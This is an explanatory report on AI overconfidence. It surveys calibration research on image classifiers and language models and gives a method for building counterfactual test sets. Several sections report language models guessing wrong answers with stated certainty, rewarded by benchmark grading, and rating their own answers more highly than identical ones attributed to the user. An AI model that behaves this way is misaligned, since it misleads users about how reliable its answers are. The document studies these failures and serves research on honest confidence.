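The predictors in these examples were all calibrated before the data changed. But neural networks are often overconfident even on data like their training data, partly because of how developers train them.

A classifier network computes a score z, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

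Confidence depends only on the gaps between the class scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 for an image classified correctly with 90% confidence, but only 0.010 at 99%. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by widening the gaps between the scores for different labels. This extra confidence is justified on the training images because nearly all the answers are right, but the gaps stay wide on new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

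Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed this explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after comparing older and newer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049. ResNet-110, with 110 layers, was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165. ECE also rose as the researchers made networks wider. It fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling past the point where accuracy was best. They note that these comparisons do not establish a cause.

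Their record of one training run supports the explanation more directly. The log loss on new images got worse for a long stretch, while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who picks the most accurate version of such a network therefore also picks a more overconfident one.

Models other than the 2017 networks also show this pattern. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning than later. It covers eight models, including image classifiers and the language models Llama and Qwen.

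### Correcting confidence with a temperature

If a network's scores lie too far apart, a developer can shrink them after training. Platt scaling does this for a yes-or-no question with a single score z. It replaces the network's probability with

σ(a × z + b),

and chooses a and b to minimize the log loss on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. Temperature scaling is a simpler version for any number of classes. It divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 4 to a gap of 2, and with two classes confidence drops from 98% to 88%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

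On ResNet-110, temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which raised ECE to 0.255 because it has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes and overfitted the 5,000 validation images. Temperature scaling adjusts only one parameter, which was enough because the network was overconfident in much the same way everywhere.

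That holds only while the new images resemble the validation images, as Guo and colleagues assume. For example, a two-class network might have 95% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean photographs, which a temperature of 1.34 would correct exactly. On blurred photographs, the same network might have 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The same temperature would lower its confidence to 84%, leaving it overconfident by 24 points. Blurred photographs would need a temperature of 5.4, which a developer could find only with labelled examples of them. Using 5.4 for all photographs would make the network underconfident on the clean ones, with 63% confidence and 90% accuracy.

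### Confidence far from the training data

No fixed temperature would prevent overconfidence on every input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged.

The proof uses the fact that such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and that inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying any input by a growing factor moves it outward in a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the leading class and every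 other class grows without limit for almost any starting input, and confidence approaches 100%.

For instance, if the gap between two classes is 0.5 × α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 92% at α = 5 and 99.3% at α = 10. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the network reaches each of these confidence levels at twice the value of α.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested real networks on images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), the median factor was 8.1, which pushes many pixels outside the permitted range. When the researchers moved the values back into the range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images.

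The same network was overconfident on unaltered images. The table compares its average confidence with that of a second version, which had extra training to give every class the same probability on noise.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training that includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the ten familiar classes) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Street-view house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other things) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
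| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

Only the first row contains images from the ten classes, so every answer in the other rows is wrong. The ordinary network is less confident on unfamiliar images, and Hein and colleagues found that its confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. But someone who read "80%" as the probability of a correct answer would still be badly misled. Training with noise removed the overconfidence on noise and most of it on house numbers, but did not reduce it on photographs of things outside the ten classes, which look most like the training data.

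High confidence far from the data is a property of ReLU networks, not of classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, gives each class nearly the same probability when the input is far from every example, because all its scores approach zero. The ReLU theorem does not directly cover language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

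### Overconfidence before training begins

Networks can be overconfident before they have learned anything. Training normally starts from random weights, which give the classes unequal scores, so an untrained network favours some classes without any evidence.

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, argued that this starting point is an underlying cause of overconfidence in trained networks. They tested this by adding a warm-up before the real training, in which the network receives random noise images with random labels, both redrawn at every step. The images carry no information about the labels, so the network's best strategy is to give each of the ten classes 10%, for an average log loss of 2.30. If it gave one class 55% and each of the others 5%, its average loss would be 2.76. The warm-up therefore pushes confidence down to chance level.

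The researchers then trained the networks on CIFAR-10 photographs as usual. In the main comparison, they trained ten six-layer networks on 4,000 photographs after a warm-up and ten without one. Confidence was significantly higher than accuracy in the networks without a warm-up, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in those with one. The warm-up reduced calibration error at every depth from two to six layers and for every training set size from 500 to 32,000 photographs. It helped most in deep networks trained on few photographs, which were also the most overconfident without it.

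The finding was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), an announcement from KAIST, the researchers' university in South Korea, links overconfidence at the start of training to the false statements of generative AI. Cheon and Paik did not test that link in the preprint. They used networks that are tiny by current standards and acknowledge that they did not test large language models, though they expect the result to carry over.

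The warm-up left the networks more accurate as well as better calibrated, so it may do more than remove an initial bias. The experiment shows that the starting state matters in small networks, but not how much of a large network's overconfidence comes from it. Most of that overconfidence could still come from the later stages of training, as Guo and colleagues' explanation implies.

The warm-up also lowered confidence on unfamiliar images, but the trained networks were tested only on house numbers. Hein and colleagues' noise training worked well on house numbers and failed on photographs of other things, so it would be more informative to test whether the warm-up does better on those photographs.

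### Which methods held up as images got worse

By 2019 researchers had many methods for improving confidence estimates, but they had tested most of them on data like the training data. Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared these methods as the test data shifted further from the training data. For images, they used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities, which made 80 distorted versions of each test set. The labels stayed the same, so the researchers could still measure accuracy and ECE.

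The comparison included an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, and several methods that average many predictions. Two of these matter most here:

- **An ensemble** consists of several networks, ten in this study, that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities.
- **Dropout** switches off a random part of one network each time it makes a prediction. The researchers averaged 128 such predictions for each image.

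Averaging several networks' predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. If two networks each give 90% to a different class, neither class can have more than 50% in the average. Confidence stays high on familiar images, where the networks mostly agree. It can fall on distorted images because the networks tend to make different mistakes, even with no separate signal that the images have changed. A fixed temperature applies the same scaling whether or not the networks disagree.

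Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew. All the methods had similarly low ECE at low intensities, but ensembles had the lowest at high intensities. Temperature scaling's ECE rose steeply, though it stayed below that of the uncorrected network. Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. Size alone did not explain the benefit, because ordinary networks with twice as many filters (the units that detect visual patterns) did no better under medium or strong distortion.

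In the advertising test, temperature scaling had a higher (worse) Brier score under shift than the uncorrected network. Ensembles did best at most levels of shift, but dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the category values were random.

The results on text were similar. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then gave it posts on ten other topics. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar topics, while temperature scaling barely raised the network's uncertainty. The methods ranked in much the same order across the tests, except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, did best under shift on MNIST, but its success on this easy data set was a poor guide to larger problems, where it was hard to use.

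### Real shifts and pretrained models

Artificial blur is easy to control, but it may not resemble the changes a classifier meets in use. In 2019, developers also trained most networks from random weights for each task, whereas they now often fine-tune a foundation model, a large model already trained on a huge and varied collection of data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) took both differences into account. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new places.

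The models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from random weights, whichever correction the researchers applied, and were also better calibrated on ordinary test data. The researchers also compared model sizes and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size. One likely reason is that a foundation model has already been trained on images that resemble the shifted ones, so the shift is smaller for it than for a model trained only on one hospital's scans.

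Temperature scaling also did better than the 2019 results suggest when Roschewitz and colleagues changed the data they fitted it on. They enlarged the validation set by about a tenth with photographs of surface textures unrelated to the task. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even the medical ones. A newer method designed for shifted data also used such photographs. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well when fitted with the same photographs, so the newer method's advantage came from the extra images and not from its more complicated formula.

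On several tasks, the models with the best calibration under shift had a higher ECE on ordinary test data. The clean and blurred photographs above show why one temperature may not suit both kinds of data. Density-aware calibration, which varies the temperature with how unusual an image is, could in principle avoid this trade-off, but it helped on some tasks, made others worse and had little effect on many.

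Changing the training had mixed results too. Roschewitz and colleagues combined a penalty on very confident predictions with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class to slightly below 100%, so that widening the gap between class scores eventually stops reducing the loss. Without later correction, models that started from random weights and used both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks their ECE was half that of ordinary training. After a correction such as temperature scaling, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

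Ensembles remained among the most effective methods, as in 2019, even with only three models each. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than applying it to the average, but often higher ECE on ordinary data. Adding texture photographs, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence on unfamiliar images and the higher temperature then lowers it too far. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each model before averaging.

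## Why do language models sound sure when the evidence is thin?

Language models can decline to answer, describe their confidence in words and reason at length before answering, which gives them causes of overconfidence that image classifiers lack. Their training also has two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant with example conversations and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely.

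### Definite answers from an uncertain model

Suppose a base model has to complete the sentence "Mary Smith was born on" for a woman whose birthday never appeared in its training data. The best it can do is give each day of the year a probability of about 0.3% and pick one at random. That token probability is well calibrated, since a random date is right about 0.3% of the time. But the finished sentence looks just as definite as one about Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the training data.

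Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated base models must make such errors even if their training data contain none. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This share estimates how much the data leave out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict the training text badly.

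Overconfidence can persist after post-training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each answer looked certain on its own, but comparing them would have revealed the model's uncertainty.

### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then pays however small p is. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

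p − L(1 − p),

which is above 0 only when p > L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

On a multiple-choice test with no penalty for wrong answers, even a random guess scores better on average than declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on open questions, guessing improves the expected score only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer.

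Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release, so a benchmark can affect how a model behaves even if the model never trains on it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its earlier, lower score had come from declining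 more often rather than from knowing less.

They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Because accuracy fell, a developer who judged the remedy by that measure would reject it.

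This argument explains why a model answers when its confidence is low, but not why its confidence is high. A model could guess to gain points and still report a 20% chance of being right. Unstated scoring rules can't be the whole problem either. In another condition, the prompt stated the penalty for errors, and the four models generally declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Yet all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9 points. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Either the models misjudged their chances, or training had made guessing too persistent for an instruction to stop it.

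These comparisons show what grading rewards, but not that grading made the models guess. Showing that would require training the same model under different grading rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) comes closer with an experiment in which a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers.

### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities because it minimizes log loss. Suppose a base model gives 90% to its preferred answer and 10% to the alternative on a type of question where the preferred answer is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the model toward 70%. The same loss made the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues overconfident because the classifiers trained on the same photographs repeatedly,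 until they got nearly all of them right. A base model trains on most of its text no more than a few times, so it never reaches that point.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not penalize overconfidence. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has 40%. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A's chance of being right stays at 60%.

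OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint this early example.

The reward can also favour confidence directly. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that such reward models often favour confident replies, correct or not (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*).

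Their own experiment separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. They tested six open-weight models on four-option questions from MMLU, a knowledge test in 57 subjects. They used three versions of each model: the base model, the post-trained model without the template, and the post-trained model with it. The table shows ECE over the token probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one.

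| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the template added 0.03. In each family, post-training worsened calibration less than half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. It also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average. Post-training combines several steps, and the experiment doesn't show whether the example conversations, the reward for right answers or the reward model worsened calibration the most.

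### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They placed each of the four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

Confidence was higher for the answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in the larger Llama model to 35 in the larger Qwen model. It also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8 to 22 points.

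Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to give it. If so, it counts its evidence twice, once in choosing the answer and again in judging it. In this experiment the inference was also wrong, because the researchers had chosen the answers. The effect was clearest for wrong answers, where it does the most harm. The model gave some of them almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's turn, but up to 60% when they appeared in the assistant's turn.

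The model was still overconfident when the answer was presented as the user's. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Across the three ways of asking, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore removed about two thirds of the excess over 100% at the lower end of the range and one third at the upper end.

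The prompts that asked for a percentage also differed slightly, with one saying "your answer" and the other "the answer". Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent wordings shifted confidence by 4 to 8 points, so wording might explain the smallest differences but probably not one of 35 points. The result here doesn't contradict Tran's, because Tran's user told the model it was wrong, whereas this user only supplied an answer.

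### Familiarity mistaken for knowledge

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described a circuit in a Claude model that by default makes the model reply that it can't answer. A name the model recognises switches this default off. This usually works, because the model has often learned facts about people whose names it recognises. It fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. For example, a question about a famous chemist's first landlord might switch off the default, and the model would then produce a plausible name.

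A model that becomes more confident when a person's name is familiar would be relying on the wrong feature of the evidence. A familiar name indicates that the training data contained a lot about the person, but the data may have contained nothing relevant to the question.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included ones with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions from which the researchers had removed a necessary document. For each question, they computed a margin before the model wrote anything:

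margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an "I don't know".

On one unanswerable question, a model's logit for its leading answer token was 3.25 higher than for its leading "I don't know" token, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable. The sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or say it didn't know 97.6% of the time.

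The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that influence the margin by learning which ones they could switch off without harming the decision. A median of 5% of a model's components mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and often fail to reverse the balance. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12 points more often than the margin did, so the model contained useful information that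 the margin didn't reflect.

A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers amplified the components that promote declining, even a thousandfold, the number of unsupported answers hardly changed. Their question sets also don't separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so the results are consistent with the familiarity account but don't test it. The margin describes a choice between answering and declining, which may not match the confidence a model reports after answering.

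### Stated confidence as a manner of speaking

Language models could sound sure regardless of the evidence if their stated confidence is partly an imitation of how people write about certainty. Their confidence ratings often cluster at the top of the scale. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy differed considerably, but their average stated confidence was mostly above 90%.

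High numbers alone don't show where the overconfidence comes from, since post-training could also produce them. The MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues helps because it includes base models. Averaging their results over the six models gives the following ECE.

| Confidence measure | Base models | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
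| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Base models were fairly well calibrated when the researchers read P(True) from the token probabilities, but not when the models had to write a percentage. Part of the problem with stated confidence therefore exists before post-training, which adds to it. The stated percentages were poorly calibrated. For comparison, one option in four is right, so a model that wrote a random number between 0 and 100 for each option would have an ECE of about 0.31, and one that always wrote 86% would have an ECE of 0.61.

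This fits the idea that models learn stated confidence from human writing, but base models haven't been trained to follow a request for a percentage, so their numbers may only show that they do the task poorly. Models also don't always overstate their confidence. Tran's small Qwen model and DeepSeek Flash both gave their trivia answers too little confidence on average, which a model that had simply learned to sound sure would not do. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train copies of one model on text with more or less confident language.

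### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Two studies of whether more reasoning helps them detect weak evidence reached opposite results.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC labels such statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. The researchers removed the label and asked a model to restore it. The test measures how well a model judges the evidence for a claim, not its confidence in its own answer.

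The average rating from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% higher than the experts' without reasoning and 21% higher when the model could use up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second set, where experts had rated how likely various substances and exposures are to cause cancer, the model's average rating was 16% higher than theirs without reasoning and 36% higher with a limit of 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration, but their accuracy figures show no steady trend. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the early gain of three points could easily be chance. The results show that some extra reasoning can raise confidence without improving accuracy, but not that every increase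 worsens calibration.

Letting the same model search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. The model may have lacked evidence rather than reasoning ability, but the search may also have sometimes found the answer itself, because the IPCC reports are online with the confidence labels printed after the statements. The gain is therefore weak evidence that search improves a model's judgment of uncertain claims.

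Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list all the solutions to problems that had many. In one task, the solutions were course timetables without conflicts, and in the other, they were subsets of some numbers that added up to a target. The model rated its confidence in its list from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this rating with the share of all solutions it had found.

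On the timetables, ECE was above 0.78 in all three model families with short reasoning. It was lower in every family with long reasoning, and below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini. As the number of solutions grew, confidence fell with long reasoning but stayed high with short reasoning, even though the short-reasoning models found a smaller share of the solutions.

Two of the three comparisons pair different models, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini with o4-mini, so differences in training could explain part of the improvement. The third uses one model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off and on. Even with reasoning on, it found just 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 0.77. But Guan and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning within one model by interrupting it at successive points. The later they stopped it, the more solutions the model had found and the less confident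 it was.

Both results can hold because reasoning plays a different role in each task. In the subset task, the prompt contains everything a model needs, and more reasoning can uncover facts that count against its earlier answer. Suppose the model must find every subset of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 that adds up to 6. It lists {1, 5} and {2, 4}, then keeps reasoning and finds {1, 2, 3}. Adding this subset improves the list but also shows that the first list was incomplete, which is a good reason to be less sure of the new one.

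A model judging a climate statement without its label lacks information about the state of the scientific literature, and if it can't search, it has only what it remembers. Further reasoning can then produce more arguments from the same memory without adding evidence. Suppose the model recalls one fact that favours a claim by odds of 3 to 1, which warrants 75% confidence if the claim started at even odds. If it restates the fact in three ways and treats the three versions as independent evidence, the odds become 27 to 1 and its confidence rises to 96%. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, the restatements increase the strength of the case but not its weight.

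In the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, models came close to an ideal observer when they wrote out the counts before answering, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because the climate and multi-solution studies also differ in which models they use and how they define confidence. A better test would take one model, vary its reasoning budget, and compare questions it can answer from the prompt with questions that depend on missing facts.

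### How the causes act together

Some of these causes are steps in the same process, so their effects can't simply be added up. Grading affects a model largely through post-training, when the developer either rewards right answers directly or keeps the version with the best score. The own-answer effect comes later, when the model has to rate a guess it has already made. A familiar name could start this sequence by making the model answer at all, though no study here has followed a single answer through all the steps.

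The causes also affect different signals, so fixing one may not fix another. A model that learned to decline to answer when it was unlikely to be right might still write "95%" beside every answer it gave. Telling the model that its answers came from the user would lower the confidence it states, but would not stop it from guessing.

Hardly any of these experiments used models released in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues included two small Qwen 3.5 models from that year. The *Nature* experiments ran in February 2026 but used models from 2025. The newest model in the own-answer test was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and both studies of reasoning length used older models still. Some newer models still guess, but the wide gap in hallucination rate between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing. We can't tell from the scores which of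 the causes Google had dealt with.

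## How is a counterfactual challenge set built?

A counterfactual challenge set changes the evidence while keeping the model and the question fixed. Most experiments on the causes of overconfidence instead compare different models, or different prompts for the same model. Counterfactual challenge sets grew out of tests that checked a model's answers but not its confidence.

### Early sets tested answers

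Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite texts so that a different label became correct. For example, a worker might turn a negative film review into a positive one. The text had to stay coherent, and workers could make no unnecessary changes. They produced 2,440 rewritten reviews and 9,064 rewritten sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise that describes a scene and a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

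A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. A network trained on the rewritten reviews classified 89.1% of the rewritten test reviews correctly but only 62.5% of the originals. The drop in both directions shows that each network had learned cues that worked only in its own kind of text, not that the rewritten reviews were simply harder.

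Even under the rule against unnecessary changes, workers can change the answer in many ways. Two workers edited each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. Each edited version therefore tests only one way to change the answer.

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, most of whom had built the original datasets, make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. This produced 5,856 edited items across ten datasets. The experts didn't look at a model's answers while editing, so that the items wouldn't be tailored to that model's mistakes. Models' scores fell on all ten datasets, by as much as 26 points on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to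 3 points on three and by 6.8 on the fourth, so greater difficulty explains only a small part of the models' losses. A contrast set can show that a model fails, but a good score doesn't prove that the model understands the task, because the experts try only a few of the possible edits.

VitaminC comes closer to testing evidence sensitivity because it keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia revisions that altered a fact. One revision changed the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million and the new one refutes it. Where they could, annotators wrote two opposing claims for each revision, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by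 the new. Together with artificial revisions, this gave 488,904 claim-evidence pairs.

A model trained on FEVER, an older fact-checking set, judged 95% of FEVER's test claims correctly. But when given a contrasting version of the evidence, it changed its verdict on only 56% of the claims. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised that share to 86%.

None of these sets measures confidence. A test for overconfidence also needs edits that make the best answer less certain without changing it, and edits that leave no answer supported by the evidence.

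### Building the set step by step

1. Choose seed items with a settled answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, drew their single-passage items from questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. A failure after the edit is then probably due to the edit. Choosing items that models fail would build the failures into the set.

2. Choose one feature to change. If an edit replaces a register with a memoir and also makes the date vaguer, a fall in confidence could come from either change.

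3. Write down how the answer and the confidence should move before any model sees the item. A direction is enough, though a size is better. Gardner and colleagues also recommend recording the type of each edit in advance. On DROP, a model scored 67.5 on items with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on items with reordered events, a difference that a single average would hide.

4. Make the edit without leaving traces. VitaminC's annotators had instructions to avoid copying exact phrases and figures from the evidence. Otherwise a model could have recognised supported claims by the words they shared with it.

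5. Have someone else check the result. Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers judge each sentence pair, settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data. Bad items can make a model look overconfident, as the faulty answer key in the study by Meyer and colleagues did.

6. Add control edits that should change nothing, such as a rewording or an irrelevant fact. Without them, a model that loses confidence after every edit would seem to be sensitive to evidence.

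7. Keep all versions of an item in the same data split, whether training, validation or test. VitaminC assigns whole Wikipedia articles to a split for this reason. Suppose each item has six versions and a developer puts a random 20% of all versions in the test set and the rest in the training set. A test version then has at least one sibling in the training data with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and a model could do well by remembering it.

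### Five kinds of edit

We can apply every kind of edit to the question about the couple's wedding date. Suppose they married on either 4 May or 11 May 1812, and both dates were equally likely before anyone looked at the sources. The item states that the parish register is right 90% of the time, a guest's letter 80% and the grandson's memoir 60%. The sources err independently, and a wrong source gives the other date.

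| Edit | Evidence after the edit | Best answer | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Register: 4 May | 4 May | 90% |
| Remove evidence | No source gives a date | Either date | 50% |
| Flip what it says | Register: 11 May | 11 May | 90% |
| Lower its reliability | Memoir: 4 May | 4 May | 60% |
| Add conflict | Register: 4 May; letter: 11 May | 4 May | 69% |
| Reword only | "They wed on 4 May, according to the register" | 4 May | 90% |

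When the sources conflict, the register gives odds of 9 to 1 for 4 May and the letter gives odds of 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for 4 May, a probability of 69%.

Flipping the evidence changes the answer but not the warranted confidence, so a model that writes "90%" beside every answer would pass as long as it reads the date correctly. Flips can therefore show that a model ignores evidence, but they are a poor test of overconfidence. Edits that make the evidence less reliable or add conflicting evidence are a better test, because they lower the warranted confidence while leaving 4 May as the best answer. A test that scored only the answer would miss a model that stayed at 90% after these edits. If an edit removes the evidence, the model should fall back to 50%, or decline to answer if the test allows it.

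A challenge item that removes evidence needs a control that removes an unimportant detail instead. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write counterfactual versions of medical and other cases, and distinguishes removing a finding that supports the conclusion from removing a nonessential detail. In the wedding item, deleting the register's date should lower confidence to 50%, while deleting the priest's name should leave it at 90%. If a model's confidence falls equally in both cases, the model may only be reacting to a shorter text.

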